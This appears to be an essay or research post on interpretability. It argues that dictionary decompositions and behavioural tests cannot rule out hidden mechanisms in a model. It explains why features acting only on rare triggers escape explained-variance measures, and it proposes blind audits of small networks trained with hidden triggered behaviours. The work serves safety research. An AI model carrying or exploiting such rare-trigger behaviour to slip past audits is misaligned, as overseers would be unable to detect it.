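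Neuroscientists can reply that three games make a poor experiment. Simple programs that add pairs of numbers would have given them a much better chance of finding the adder. They can also object that brains are organised differently from chips, with more specialised areas and much more redundancy. Much of the explanation for Donkey Kong is also in the game's code, which no study of the transistors alone could supply.

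These are fair objections to judging neuroscience by this result, but it is still risky to name a part after the task used to find it. Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons to add months, weekdays and ordinary numbers. A researcher who tested only calendar questions could easily have labelled them "month neurons", and removing them would have seemed to confirm the label.

### Claims that something is absent

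An incomplete decomposition can still show that a mechanism exists. If researchers find latents that make a model flatter its users, and changing those latents changes the flattery as predicted, the part of the model left unexplained doesn't undo the finding. But the claim that a model has no harmful mechanism also covers the unexplained part, where such a mechanism could be.

A decomposition can leave a small residual and still miss many rare features. Suppose about 100 independent features, each with strength 1, are active on a typical token, so that the total variance is about 100. A feature of the same strength that is active on one token in a million contributes about a millionth to that total, or one hundred-millionth of the variance. A dictionary that explained 99.99% of the variance could therefore have missed 10,000 such features. Explained variance would also barely change if the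 dictionary missed a mechanism that acts only on a rare trigger.

Testing a model's behaviour helps only to a limited extent. If the model behaves well on *n* randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in *n* prompts of that kind. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million prompts, and still wouldn't account for someone deliberately searching for a prompt that triggers misbehaviour.

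A company could instead run the model with the residuals removed, so that nothing hidden in them could affect the output. The company's claim would then be about the altered model, which might be much less capable. When Marks and colleagues removed these residuals, or error terms, from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, they severely disrupted the model. Removing the residuals also wouldn't answer Nanda's objection that a harmful plan could be built from neurons whose individual meanings are harmless.

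### A trained network with a known list

Researchers lack a trained network whose important features they already know from independent evidence. Synthetic data come with a complete list of features but don't come from a trained network, and the list for trained chess networks is only partial. The survey proposes a benchmark that would first establish which listed variables a network represents, controlling for clues in the surface of the input. It would then score dictionaries on the directions they find and on when their latents are active.

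Such a network could also show which measures of omission are worth reporting. Researchers could fit many dictionaries to it and check whether those with more unexplained variance, or more influence passing through their error terms, also miss more of the listed features. If unexplained variance didn't predict the share of features missed, there would be little reason to worry about the 19% floor or to take comfort from getting below it.

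Claims that a network lacks a behaviour would need a further test. Researchers could train many small networks and give half of them a hidden behaviour, with triggers that range from common to extremely rare. Analysts who didn't know which half was which would decompose each network and report whether they found a hidden behaviour. The results would show how often they were wrong to report none, for each trigger frequency. Good results wouldn't establish that a much larger model has no hidden behaviours, but analysts who regularly missed the rare triggers in small networks would have no good basis for claiming that a large one had no such triggers.
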